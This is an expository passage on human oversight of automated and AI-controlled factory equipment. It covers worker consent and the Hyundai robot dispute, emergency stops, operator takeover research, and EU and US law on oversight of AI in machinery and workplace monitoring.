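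Porter and colleagues suggest that trustworthy regulators could consent on people's behalf where individual consent isn't feasible. This might work for the distance between a person and a robot, which a regulator can check better than most workers can. It works less well for the timing camera, since a regulator doesn't know how much the workers would mind it.

Another part of their argument seems more useful here. It holds that no group should bear only the risks of a system, and that people who get little in return for those risks should receive compensation. In the robo-taxi example, taxi drivers who might lose their jobs could get retraining or other work. But a system counts as acceptable if nobody affected could *reasonably* reject it, even if some people do reject it, so an employer could be tempted to decide for itself that the workers' objections are unreasonable. The proposed safeguard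 is that the affected groups, or representatives they trust, help reach an agreement that the most powerful party doesn't dominate.

### Collective agreement and the Hyundai dispute

Workers can refuse much more effectively together, through a union or a works council (a body that employees elect to represent them within a company). A union can refuse a monitoring camera without singling out any one worker, and can bargain over what the company does with the recordings. But it can't represent everyone's wishes. A majority may accept monitoring in exchange for higher pay while a minority hates it, and temporary workers may have no vote.

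In January 2026, the parent group of South Korea's Hyundai Motor announced plans to mass-produce Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, and use it in factories. Hyundai Motor's union replied that no robot could enter the production floor without a labour-management agreement, as Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*.

The union was mainly worried about jobs. The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor’s humanoid push meets labor wall* gives an estimate that keeping one position staffed around the clock takes three workers and costs about 300 million won a year. Industry estimates put the cost of an Atlas robot at 200 million won, plus 14 million a year for maintenance. If one robot could replace all three workers, it would pay for itself in about eight months. Experts told the newspaper that replacing skilled workers on a large scale was probably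 decades away, but the union would have much less bargaining power if it waited until then.

By June, Hyundai Motor's union was preparing to use the threat of a strike to win job protections against Atlas robots, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026). The strikes that followed, which were also about pay, totalled 60 hours. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts the lost production at around 55,200 vehicles.

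The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August, with a union vote due on 31 August. It included a pay rise and an agreement to share information on new projects. Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 technical workers over two years and to work with the union when introducing new technology, according to the Korean news report *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026). These terms look closer to a right to information and consultation than to the veto the union had demanded, but no individual worker could have obtained them by declining to sign a form.

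Some people in the industry think this much conflict is unnecessary. In Chea's *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant* (2026), the general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics says that Germany's strong unions understand the benefits of humanoid robots and support them. But the article's two examples, a BMW plant in South Carolina and a Mercedes-Benz plant in Hungary, don't show that workers in Germany have agreed to anything.

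Hyundai can also try the robots where the union has no say. It always planned to start with its plant in Georgia, US, where The Korea Herald reports no union resistance. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports that Atlas is now training there. By the time Hyundai proposes the robots for its Korean plants, it may be able to call them proven technology. The Korean workers would then negotiate over a system that other people had tested without the same chance to refuse it.

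## Stopping, overriding and taking over

A person who had no chance to refuse a machine's decision may still be able to interrupt it. The operator of the imagined bracket plant might press an emergency stop, change the oven's target temperature, switch the oven to manual control or restart the line after a fault. Pressing the emergency stop takes a second and requires no understanding of the fault, but learning to run the oven well by hand could take months.

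### Emergency stops

IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What the machine does | The robot in the imagined plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power to its motors immediately | Brakes clamp the arm wherever it is, and the tray may slip |
| 1 | Slows down under control, then loses power | The arm slows along its path, stops and then loses power |
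| 2 | Slows down under control and keeps its power | The arm holds the tray still, ready to continue |

ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. After a category 2 stop the robot still has power, so a fault could set it moving again. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately and doesn't rely on the electronics that drive the motors, but a heavy arm may stop sooner with a category 1 stop, which uses the motors to slow it down before cutting power.

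An emergency stop must override every other function in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. It only allows someone to give a separate start command.

Software that chooses its own actions makes stopping more complicated. A stop button on a robot's fence may not stop the learning controller, which might keep sending new targets to an oven. If the oven stores these targets, it could follow an outdated one when it restarts. The plant's engineers therefore have to decide which commands a stop cancels and which other machines it should also stop.

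### Changing a setting, switching to manual and restarting

Changing a setting is the mildest intervention, but it may not last. If the operator lowers the oven's target from 186 to 180 °C, the controller may raise it again at the next load because 186 °C is still the best setting according to its data. The operator needs a way to hold the new value until someone releases it.

Switching to manual gives the operator control, but switching back can disturb the process. If the operator has been holding the oven at 180 °C and the controller still has 186 °C stored, the heaters may surge when automatic control resumes. Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, in which the controller tracks the manual setting while it is inactive and starts from that setting when it takes over again.

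Restarting may require more judgement than stopping. If someone stops the line 25 minutes into a 40-minute cure, the operator has to decide whether the brackets can finish curing or are scrap, which depends on how far they have cooled. The robot's software may also still record a tray in the gripper after the operator has removed it by hand. Restarting the line as if nothing had changed could damage the next tray, and any restart is dangerous if someone is still inside the cell.

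### Toyota's self-stopping machines

Toyota's practice of stopping production at the first abnormality began with a loom that Sakichi Toyoda designed to stop by itself when a thread broke or ran out, so that it wouldn't weave faulty cloth. Toyota later applied the idea to making cars and called it *jidoka*, or automation with a human touch. A machine or a worker detects an abnormality and stops work. People then correct the immediate problem, look for the cause and try to prevent a recurrence.

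This is a sensible division of work. The machine detects the fault, so one worker can look after several machines without watching each one, and people do the diagnosis and repair, which are much harder to automate. Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who wrote about Toyota's methods, claimed that this arrangement could provide 90% of the benefits of full automation. That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but factories have used the practice for decades, unlike most of the ideas below.

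Stopping a loom automatically when a thread breaks works well partly because a stopped loom is harmless and a broken thread is easy to detect. A worn fan in an oven with a learning controller is harder to detect, because the controller compensates for the wear. The oven would have to stop, or at least alert an operator, when the controller was making unusually large corrections to produce a normal result.

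### When stopping is dangerous

A safe state is a condition in which a machine or process can be left alone without causing harm. For a robot, this usually means standing still without power. A glass furnace has to stay hot, because molten glass that solidifies inside can wreck it. If a burner's flame goes out, the control system must cut the gas to that burner immediately to prevent an explosion, but something else must keep heating the furnace.

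A continuous chemical process can have the same problem. Some reactions release heat, so operators stopping one may have to cut off the incoming chemicals while keeping the cooling and stirring on. If a single button switched everything off, the chemicals already in the reactor could continue to heat up.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Systems that a person or machine must stabilise instead, such as an aircraft in the air, are more difficult. Stopping a continuous plant may also mean losing days of production, which gives operators a reason to wait and hope that the fault clears.

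### A time budget for the oven

Process safety time is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if no person or safety system acts. An operator can protect against a fault only if the whole response fits within that time.

As an illustration, suppose the plant's resin gives off heat as it cures, and a cooling system removes the excess. The cooling fails when the oven is at 180 °C, and the load may catch fire at 220 °C. If the temperature rises by 4 °C a minute, the operator has 10 minutes to open the emergency vents by hand, or only five if it rises by 8 °C a minute.

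| Step | Time it takes | Temperature afterwards, at 4 °C a minute | Temperature afterwards, at 8 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm detects the rise | 1 minute | 184 °C | 188 °C |
| The operator notices the alarm | 1 minute | 188 °C | 196 °C |
| The operator works out the cause | 3 minutes | 200 °C | 220 °C |
| The operator reaches and opens the vents | 2 minutes | 208 °C | 236 °C |
| The vents begin to cool the oven | 2 minutes | 216 °C | 252 °C |
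| Total | 9 minutes | | |

At the slower rate the operator succeeds with one minute to spare. If working out the cause took five minutes instead of three, the response would take 11 minutes and fail. At the faster rate, the load reaches 220 °C just as the operator understands the problem, so an automatic trip has to act.

The plant's existing trip isn't enough, because it only cuts the heaters and the resin would go on producing heat. The trip would also have to open the vents by 204 °C, because the temperature rises another 16 °C in the two minutes they need to take effect. If they opened at the present trip point of 210 °C, the load could reach 226 °C.

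The learning controller can also leave the operator too little time to save the oven, without breaking any rule. It may set the oven as high as 190 °C, which leaves a margin of only 30 °C. Even at the slower rate, the operator then has seven and a half minutes for a job that takes nine. Whoever approves the controller's temperature range therefore also decides whether a person can still intervene in time.

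Bainbridge considers manual shutdown usable if it is safe to wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the process. For failures between these extremes, operators can gain time with responses practised until almost automatic, and machines can take some of the actions if there are too many for one person.

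### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks tend to be the hardest, such as dealing with faults the designers didn't foresee. The operator is also less practiced, because the automation has taken over the routine work.

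She cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may control the plant like a beginner. They may also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

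Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The bracket plant's time budget allows only three minutes for diagnosis.

Watching the automation more closely isn't a realistic solution. Research on vigilance suggests that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. People also check a machine less when it has worked well for a long time, which researchers call complacency. A complacent operator doesn't look for contrary evidence, which distinguishes complacency from automation bias. Making operators write down readings may not help, because they can copy numbers without thinking about them.

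A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, so asking a person to check those decisions is also odd in principle. Bainbridge thinks the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Even that is difficult when the automation hides a fault by correcting for it, as the learning controller does with the worn fan. She recommends that automatic systems also monitor themselves for unusual corrections, and that they fail obviously.

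Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies and includes no new experiment. But one of her concerns has become easier to appreciate since 1983. She wrote that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. At the Japanese distillation column, veteran operators who had set the valves themselves could judge whether the AI's instructions made sense. People who join the plant now may never get the experience they would need to do that.

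*The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* found that the problems Bainbridge described persisted in later technology, but it relied on published cases and couldn't determine how common they were. If Bainbridge is right, the plants that need intervention least often should spend the most on training for it, although a manager looking for savings would probably spend the least there.

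### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested part of this argument with a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of a given function, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

The rank correlation calculated for each experiment runs from −1, meaning that the measure always fell as automation increased, to +1, meaning that it always rose.

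| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help while it worked and hurt when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size, so a plant can't use them to estimate how many minutes a takeover would lose.

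The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions. There the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for takeover. This suggests that operators should keep some part in choosing actions if the plant may need them to take over. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured takeover, so the −0.90 is based on very little data.

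Most of the 18 experiments used students. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces. This is an obvious weakness when predicting how an experienced operator would cope with a failing oven.

A newer and larger experiment supports the finding about takeover, though again with students. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 participants manage simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft that might conflict, and they decided what to do. For the rest, it resolved conflicts by itself. The automation missed 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups, and participants who had only the highlighting resolved the missed ones faster.

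Participants also resolved fewer missed conflicts when they were more tired or had a higher workload than usual. In an earlier study by the same group, people took over more slowly after their trust in the automation had risen, but in the new study, people caught more of the missed conflicts when they had more trust than usual. Complacency therefore probably has causes besides too much trust, and telling operators to trust the machine less may not help.

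### Nuclear crews who kept their awareness

The strongest challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from nuclear control rooms. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how the crews dealt with failures.

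Earlier studies at the same simulator laboratory had similar results. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes one in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. Experts looking for moments when operators had lost track of the process identified 17 probable cases, and 127 in which operators had kept up. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

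They also collected six studies from realistic settings, two of them nuclear. Five measured situation awareness, and none found that it fell as automation increased. This is reasonable evidence that professionals cope better than students do, although the participants in one of the nuclear studies were mostly engineers working alone rather than operating crews.

Jamieson and Skraaning's deeper objection is that nobody may be able to measure the degree of automation in real work. For six nuclear scenarios, they tried to calculate it from how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how much people did by hand. Depending on the formula, the scenarios could be ranked in almost any order. They also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results are a poor basis for predicting what operators will do.

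Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2020 experiment:

- The automation never failed. A valve in the plant did, while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working.
- The measure of awareness asked which plant readings were important, not what their current values were.
- The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.
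- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare routine work with failures.

The objection about the valve seems the most important, but it also shows why both sides' results are useful. If the cooling in the bracket plant fails while the learning controller works normally, the nuclear experiment is the better guide, and it suggests that good automation needn't make the operator worse at handling the failure. If the controller itself fails and the operator has to choose temperatures by hand, the meta-analysis is more relevant.

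Other studies of complex work don't settle the question. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants improved performance and reduced workload, but lowered situation awareness. Balfe reports in *Impact of Automation* that performance in a complex control setting was most consistent under the highest level of automation, and that workload fell even during disruptions. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question remains open for real workplaces, which still seems right.

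### When an override makes things worse

Even a skilled operator can do harm by overriding automation that is usually right. The Siemens workers without heatmaps did this when they overruled the AI's correct predictions. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made a system perform worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work.

Whether overrides help depends on three rates. Let p be the share of the machine's decisions that are bad, c the share of bad decisions that the operator catches, and f the share of good decisions that the operator wrongly overrules. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, intervention reduces the total number of mistakes only when:

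c × p > f × (1 − p)

Suppose a learning controller makes 1,000 decisions and 10 are bad. An operator who catches eight of the bad ones but wrongly overrules 3% of the good ones prevents eight mistakes and causes about 30. To do more good than harm, this operator would have to overrule fewer than about 0.8% of the good decisions, and that limit falls as the controller makes fewer bad decisions.

But the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. If a bad decision costs 20 times as much as a needless override, the 10 bad decisions would cost 200 units without the operator. With the operator, the two bad decisions the operator misses would cost 40 units and the 30 needless overrides would cost 30, for a total of 70, so the operator is worth having.

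Some interventions should be easier to make than others. Pausing before the next load delays production by only a few minutes, so an operator should feel free to do it on a vague suspicion. Changing the temperature mid-cure could spoil the load, so the operator should check the evidence again first. If a process is dangerous to stop, even a pause may need that check.

### Drills and scheduled manual work

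Despite her pessimism, Bainbridge suggests that plants can give operators practice by letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by providing a simulator where that is impractical. Some operators may want manual control anyway. She mentions an automated plant where operators switched to manual on the night shift unless the managers were there.

In the bracket plant, the operator could run one of the 12 loads in each shift by hand, with the trip still active. If this spoiled five extra brackets, they would be 0.7% of the shift's 720. An operator who worked 200 shifts a year would get 200 practice loads, compared with perhaps two real takeovers. However, the oven would be working normally for most of this practice, so the operator would maintain a feel for the controls more than the ability to diagnose a fault.

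Drills can cover faults that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the real oven. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

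A plant could also create false failures during normal production to keep operators alert. Bainbridge warns against this because operators would stop trusting the automation. The bracket plant might test its approvals with deliberately bad proposals, which carry the same risk. Managers should keep these tests rare and tell operators about them.

These suggestions are plausible, but the experiments above provide little evidence about them. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people by exposing them to automation failures beforehand, so the average takeover result comes from people who lacked the kind of drill a careful plant would provide.

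### Earlier handover

Operators may also do better if the machine alerts them sooner when it needs help. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) distinguishes a planned handover from an emergency takeover. A self-driving car that is about to leave the roads it can handle may give its driver time to prepare, and can pull over if the driver isn't ready. A driver who must watch constantly and be ready to take over at any moment has a much harder job, which Frizell and Weir consider unrealistic for any long drive.

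The oven's controller could follow the planned version. If its target drifted to 186 °C, it could alert the operator to examine the oven before the next load. If nobody came, it would finish the current cure safely and not start another.

Earlier handover doesn't help with sudden failures. Frizell and Weir point out that a warship may suffer battle damage without warning, leaving an unprepared operator to handle a very complex situation. They also argue that a system that only occasionally works alone doesn't free people for much else, but one that works alone most of the time leaves them with too little experience. Their argument draws on cars and warships, but they didn't test it in either or in a factory.

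### Sharing tasks with the machine

Another way to keep people in practice is to let the division of work change with the situation. In adaptive automation, the system might take over more when the operator is busy and hand some tasks back when things are quiet. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of such arrangements and found modest benefits:

| Outcome | Average improvement, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
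|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Handling failures and staying aware | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

An improvement of 0.30 means that about 62% of people with adaptive automation would do better than the average person without it. But the comparison group sometimes had fixed automation and sometimes had none, so the figure doesn't show precisely how much a highly automated plant would gain by handing tasks back to people.

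Systems that changed who was in control in response to the operator's condition, such as a high workload, brought the largest benefits. Those that took over after the operator performed badly brought the smallest and least consistent benefits, and could annoy people who were about to correct their own mistakes. Johnson suggests that fixed automation may do almost as well in some simpler manufacturing tasks. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance afterwards, and one of these found a slight decline.

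A plant could instead give the operator a simple aid alongside the more powerful automation. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control. Highlighting possible conflicts could help people when the automation that resolved them failed, but it made people worse at noticing that failure if the highlighting failed too. For the oven, a separate display comparing the front and back temperatures would help only if it didn't use the same sensor as the controller.

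Showing operators what the automation is doing may not be enough either. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that this helped with automation of individual plant components. They couldn't reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what a foundation-model agent would do.

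Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial in a working factory to find out whether drills, manual loads, earlier handovers or shared tasks preserve operators' ability to take over. A manufacturer with several similar plants could start one cheaply. Operators at half the plants would run one load by hand each shift, and after a year all the operators would face the same unannounced cooling failure on a simulator. The manufacturer could then compare how long the two groups took to open the vents, and how many in each group opened them in time.

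## What law requires of human oversight

The law generally does not require manufacturers to test how well their operators take over. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, has detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only "high-risk" AI systems, which probably exclude most factory AI. For high-risk systems, the oversight duties start no earlier than 2 December 2027.

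### Which factory systems count as high-risk

Factory AI can be high-risk because it affects the safety of a machine or because it manages workers.

AI in a machine usually has to be a safety component to qualify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the current definition. A component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance, automates a task or checks quality doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

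The machine must also be of a kind that needs an outside body to assess it. According to a UK government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), only machines on the EU's list for outside assessment can be high-risk by this route. A listed machine can still be high-risk if its manufacturer is allowed to skip the outside assessor by following agreed standards.

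The oversight requirements therefore probably don't apply to the learning controller on the imagined plant's oven. Its purpose is to reduce rejects and save energy. Someone could argue that its failure endangers people, since with the wrong resin even a temperature inside its limits might start a fire. But industrial ovens aren't on the list, so under the machinery rules the requirements wouldn't apply even if that argument succeeded. This is strange, because the danger depends on the resin and the temperature, not on whether the machine is listed.

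The AI Act's own list of high-risk uses includes hiring, promoting and dismissing workers, allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating their performance. This probably covers a camera that times each worker's tasks to evaluate the worker, but not software that gives the next job to whoever is free.

| AI in the imagined plant | High-risk? | Why | When oversight duties start |
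|---|---|---|---|
| Learning controller on the oven | Probably not | It optimises the process, and ovens aren't on the list | No date |
| Camera that rejects brackets | Probably not | It checks quality and protects nobody from the machine | No date |
| Learned vision system that stops the robot when someone approaches | Yes | It has a safety function and needs outside assessment | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
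| Camera that times and evaluates workers | Yes | It monitors performance | 2 December 2027, under the AI Act |

The UK government's discussions with industry suggested that few machines currently meet the conditions. The government describes the machinery rules as preparing for a market that is still developing.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act obliges a high-risk system's provider, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight measures must suit the risks and the context, as Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, point out. The duties fit the three powers that Mo and colleagues describe unevenly:

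| Power | What people must be able to do | What Article 14 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias | How well they must understand it |
| Consenting | Decide not to use the system, or disregard its output | Whether the system may act before anyone agrees |
| Intervening | Override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state | Whether they will have enough time |

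Consent is the weakest of the three because Article 14 requires prior human confirmation only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For those systems, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other high-risk systems may act first and leave the operator to object or intervene. This is reasonable for a robot that has to stop within a fraction of a second, but a supplier can't cite Article 14 as proof that operators approve what its system does.

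The right to reverse an output is also less useful in a factory than in an office, because a manager can withdraw a bad performance score but a cured bracket can't be returned to its uncured state. The requirement to stop in a safe state suits machinery better, because it rules out a stop button that would leave a reaction heating up without cooling.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer, here the plant, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. The Act doesn't require their consent, though national law may give a works council a say.

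### How the Omnibus changed the rules for machines

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but delayed their duties by 16 months for AI that manages workers and by a year for AI in products. The European Union explained that the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

Article 14 would originally have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery, but the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where Article 14 and most other articles don't apply. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

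Manufacturers should find this simpler. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, says that in principle they won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Workers could end up with much the same protection, but nobody can judge that until the Commission has written the new requirements.

The list of rules that the Commission must carry over leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires the plant to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to do it. A manufacturer will have to build a machine that people can oversee, but the plant won't have that duty under the AI Act. General workplace law still requires employers to train workers to use equipment safely, but this is a weaker guarantee, and skills and authority are what operators seem most likely to lack when they have to take over.

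The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers ordinary AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Read literally, the Omnibus applies this weaker duty to the oven's learning controller but not to a high-risk vision system in a machine, because the article on AI knowledge isn't among the few that still apply to such systems.

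If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a worker-monitoring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical units after that date without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. Retraining the software on new data can change a system's behaviour more than a new casing or screen would, but it's unclear whether retraining would always count as a significant change.

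One change allows an employer, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias that is likely to cause discrimination or other serious harm. This could make it easier to compare a monitoring system's error rates across groups. But the employer must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. The change also doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

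### Autonomous machines and machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Its main rules are due to start on 20 January 2027. The Omnibus didn't change that date, and the Department for the Economy repeated it in August 2026. Some older guides give 14 January, but a table by the consultancy IBF Solutions shows that a correction moved the date to 20 January.

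Machines that reach the EU market before 20 January must meet the 2006 directive instead, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The imagined plant's existing robot would therefore stay under the old rules. If the plant later made a substantial modification that created new hazards, it could take on a manufacturer's duties.

The regulation has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle that carries trays between buildings. Where relevant, the vehicle must have a supervisory function, which gives a remote supervisor an accurate view of its movements and warns of danger. The supervisor may use this function only to stop or start the vehicle or to move it to a safe position. The supervisor may start it remotely only if they can see the area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. The vehicle must not run when the supervisory function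 is off.

This requirement is much more concrete than Article 14. It describes a person on the loop, who supervises but doesn't approve each turn a vehicle makes. The short list of commands also limits what an intruder could do with the supervisor's password. But the regulation can't make the supervisor watch the screen, and a supervisor with 30 vehicles might look at each one only occasionally.

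Other rules cover machines whose behaviour changes as they learn or that operate with varying degrees of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machines at any time to keep them safe. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

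These rules, which mostly require what careful engineers already do, apply whether or not the AI Act classes a system as high-risk. A new oven with a learning controller would probably have to meet them, even though Article 14 would never apply to it. The manufacturer would need to set fixed limits around the learned part of the controller, much like the plant's temperature band and separate trip.

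A safety component that itself learns always needs an outside assessment. The regulation's term for such behaviour, "self-evolving", clearly covers a scanner that keeps learning after installation, but less clearly covers software that engineers train once and then freeze. Frozen software is easier to test, but it can still have been badly trained, so there is a good case for assessing both.

### Rules in the United Kingdom and the United States

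The Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland under the agreement on trade after Brexit, but the AI Act currently doesn't. The EU thinks it should, and the UK hasn't decided. A machine sold in Northern Ireland could therefore have to meet oversight requirements that the Commission copied from the AI Act, even though the Act itself doesn't apply there.

In Great Britain, the government plans to bring its 2008 machinery rules into line with the EU regulation and is considering what to require of AI. British law already recognises machinery that meets the EU's requirements, so a manufacturer that sells in both markets has little reason to build a less supervised version for Britain.

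The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules about guarding machines and locking out their power, and on employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Industry safety standards for robots can help show what a careful employer should have known. None of these rules gives an operator a general right to understand or override a robot's choices.

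The lockout rule does cover the work in which many people have died. It exempts minor servicing during normal production if the task is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and the employer provides other effective protection. An employer might argue that clearing a jam qualifies, but this would be hard to justify if the robot chose its own recovery movements.

### Automated decisions about workers

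European workers already have some protection while the AI Act's duties are on hold. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Dismissal would clearly qualify. There are exceptions, such as when the worker has given explicit consent, but in some of these cases the worker can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

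California has moved in the same direction with a September 2026 law targeting dismissals that AI decides alone. The state's privacy rules, which many employers must follow from January 2027, are a useful guide to what "alone" should mean. Under these rules, human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

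That definition would exclude a manager who confirms 40 dismissals in ten minutes, but not necessarily a careful manager misled by a biased score, as could happen in the hiring experiment in Italy and Germany. A ban on AI-only decisions usefully makes someone answerable for a dismissal, but it won't remove the bias.

### Whether a legal duty produces working oversight

Nobody can yet measure the effect of the AI Act's oversight duties, because they haven't started. Saghafian and colleagues reviewed 12 articles on oversight of automated systems, several of them about vehicles and ships. They searched for the articles in November 2022, before the Act was final, so their review can suggest what oversight needs but not whether a law provides it.

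They argue that an overseer needs enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and enough power to change it. The text of Article 14 covers both. But one reviewed paper reports that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take control. An oven operator may have that long, but someone in the path of a robot arm doesn't. Under a careless reading of the law, a stop button could be enough in both cases, though it might be useful only for the oven.

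Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set a more demanding test. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from law, psychology and computing, and has at least three layers of oversight:

- Real-time oversight corrects or stops individual outputs. In the bracket plant, the operator holds the oven at 180 °C when a proposed rise looks wrong.
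- Systemic oversight looks for patterns over a longer period and changes the system. A process engineer compares false rejections by supplier and has the camera retrained.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A manager checks that operators have had their training, and can order changes if the system no longer meets the requirements.

This division suits the plant's problems. The operator at the oven can't see that the camera is biased or that the target temperature has crept up over two months, but an engineer with the records can. Putting all the oversight in the operator's job description wouldn't make the plant safe, though it might satisfy a lawyer. A small plant may not have three people for the three layers, but one engineer could set aside an hour a week for the records.

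Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and a template for documenting oversight, but they do not test whether plants with all three layers have fewer accidents. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. A legal duty to name an overseer could make this worse, because a company may name the night-shift operator, give that person 30 proposals an hour to review and blame them when a bad one gets through.

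Inspectors could make this harder by asking for results as well as job descriptions. They could ask how many deliberately bad proposals the operators refused, how long the last drill took, and when someone last used the authority to retrain the camera. Article 14 doesn't require a plant to keep such figures, but the unfinished technical standards could.

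## Should full autonomy remain the goal?

European lawmakers decided that people should oversee high-risk AI, but didn't have to decide whether people should stay involved once machines can work without them. Some engineers expect that people will no longer be needed as the technology matures, while others want people to keep authority however good it becomes. There is also a case for removing people from dangerous work, and a more sceptical view that many supervisors of complex machines already have little real control.

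### Until the machines are good enough

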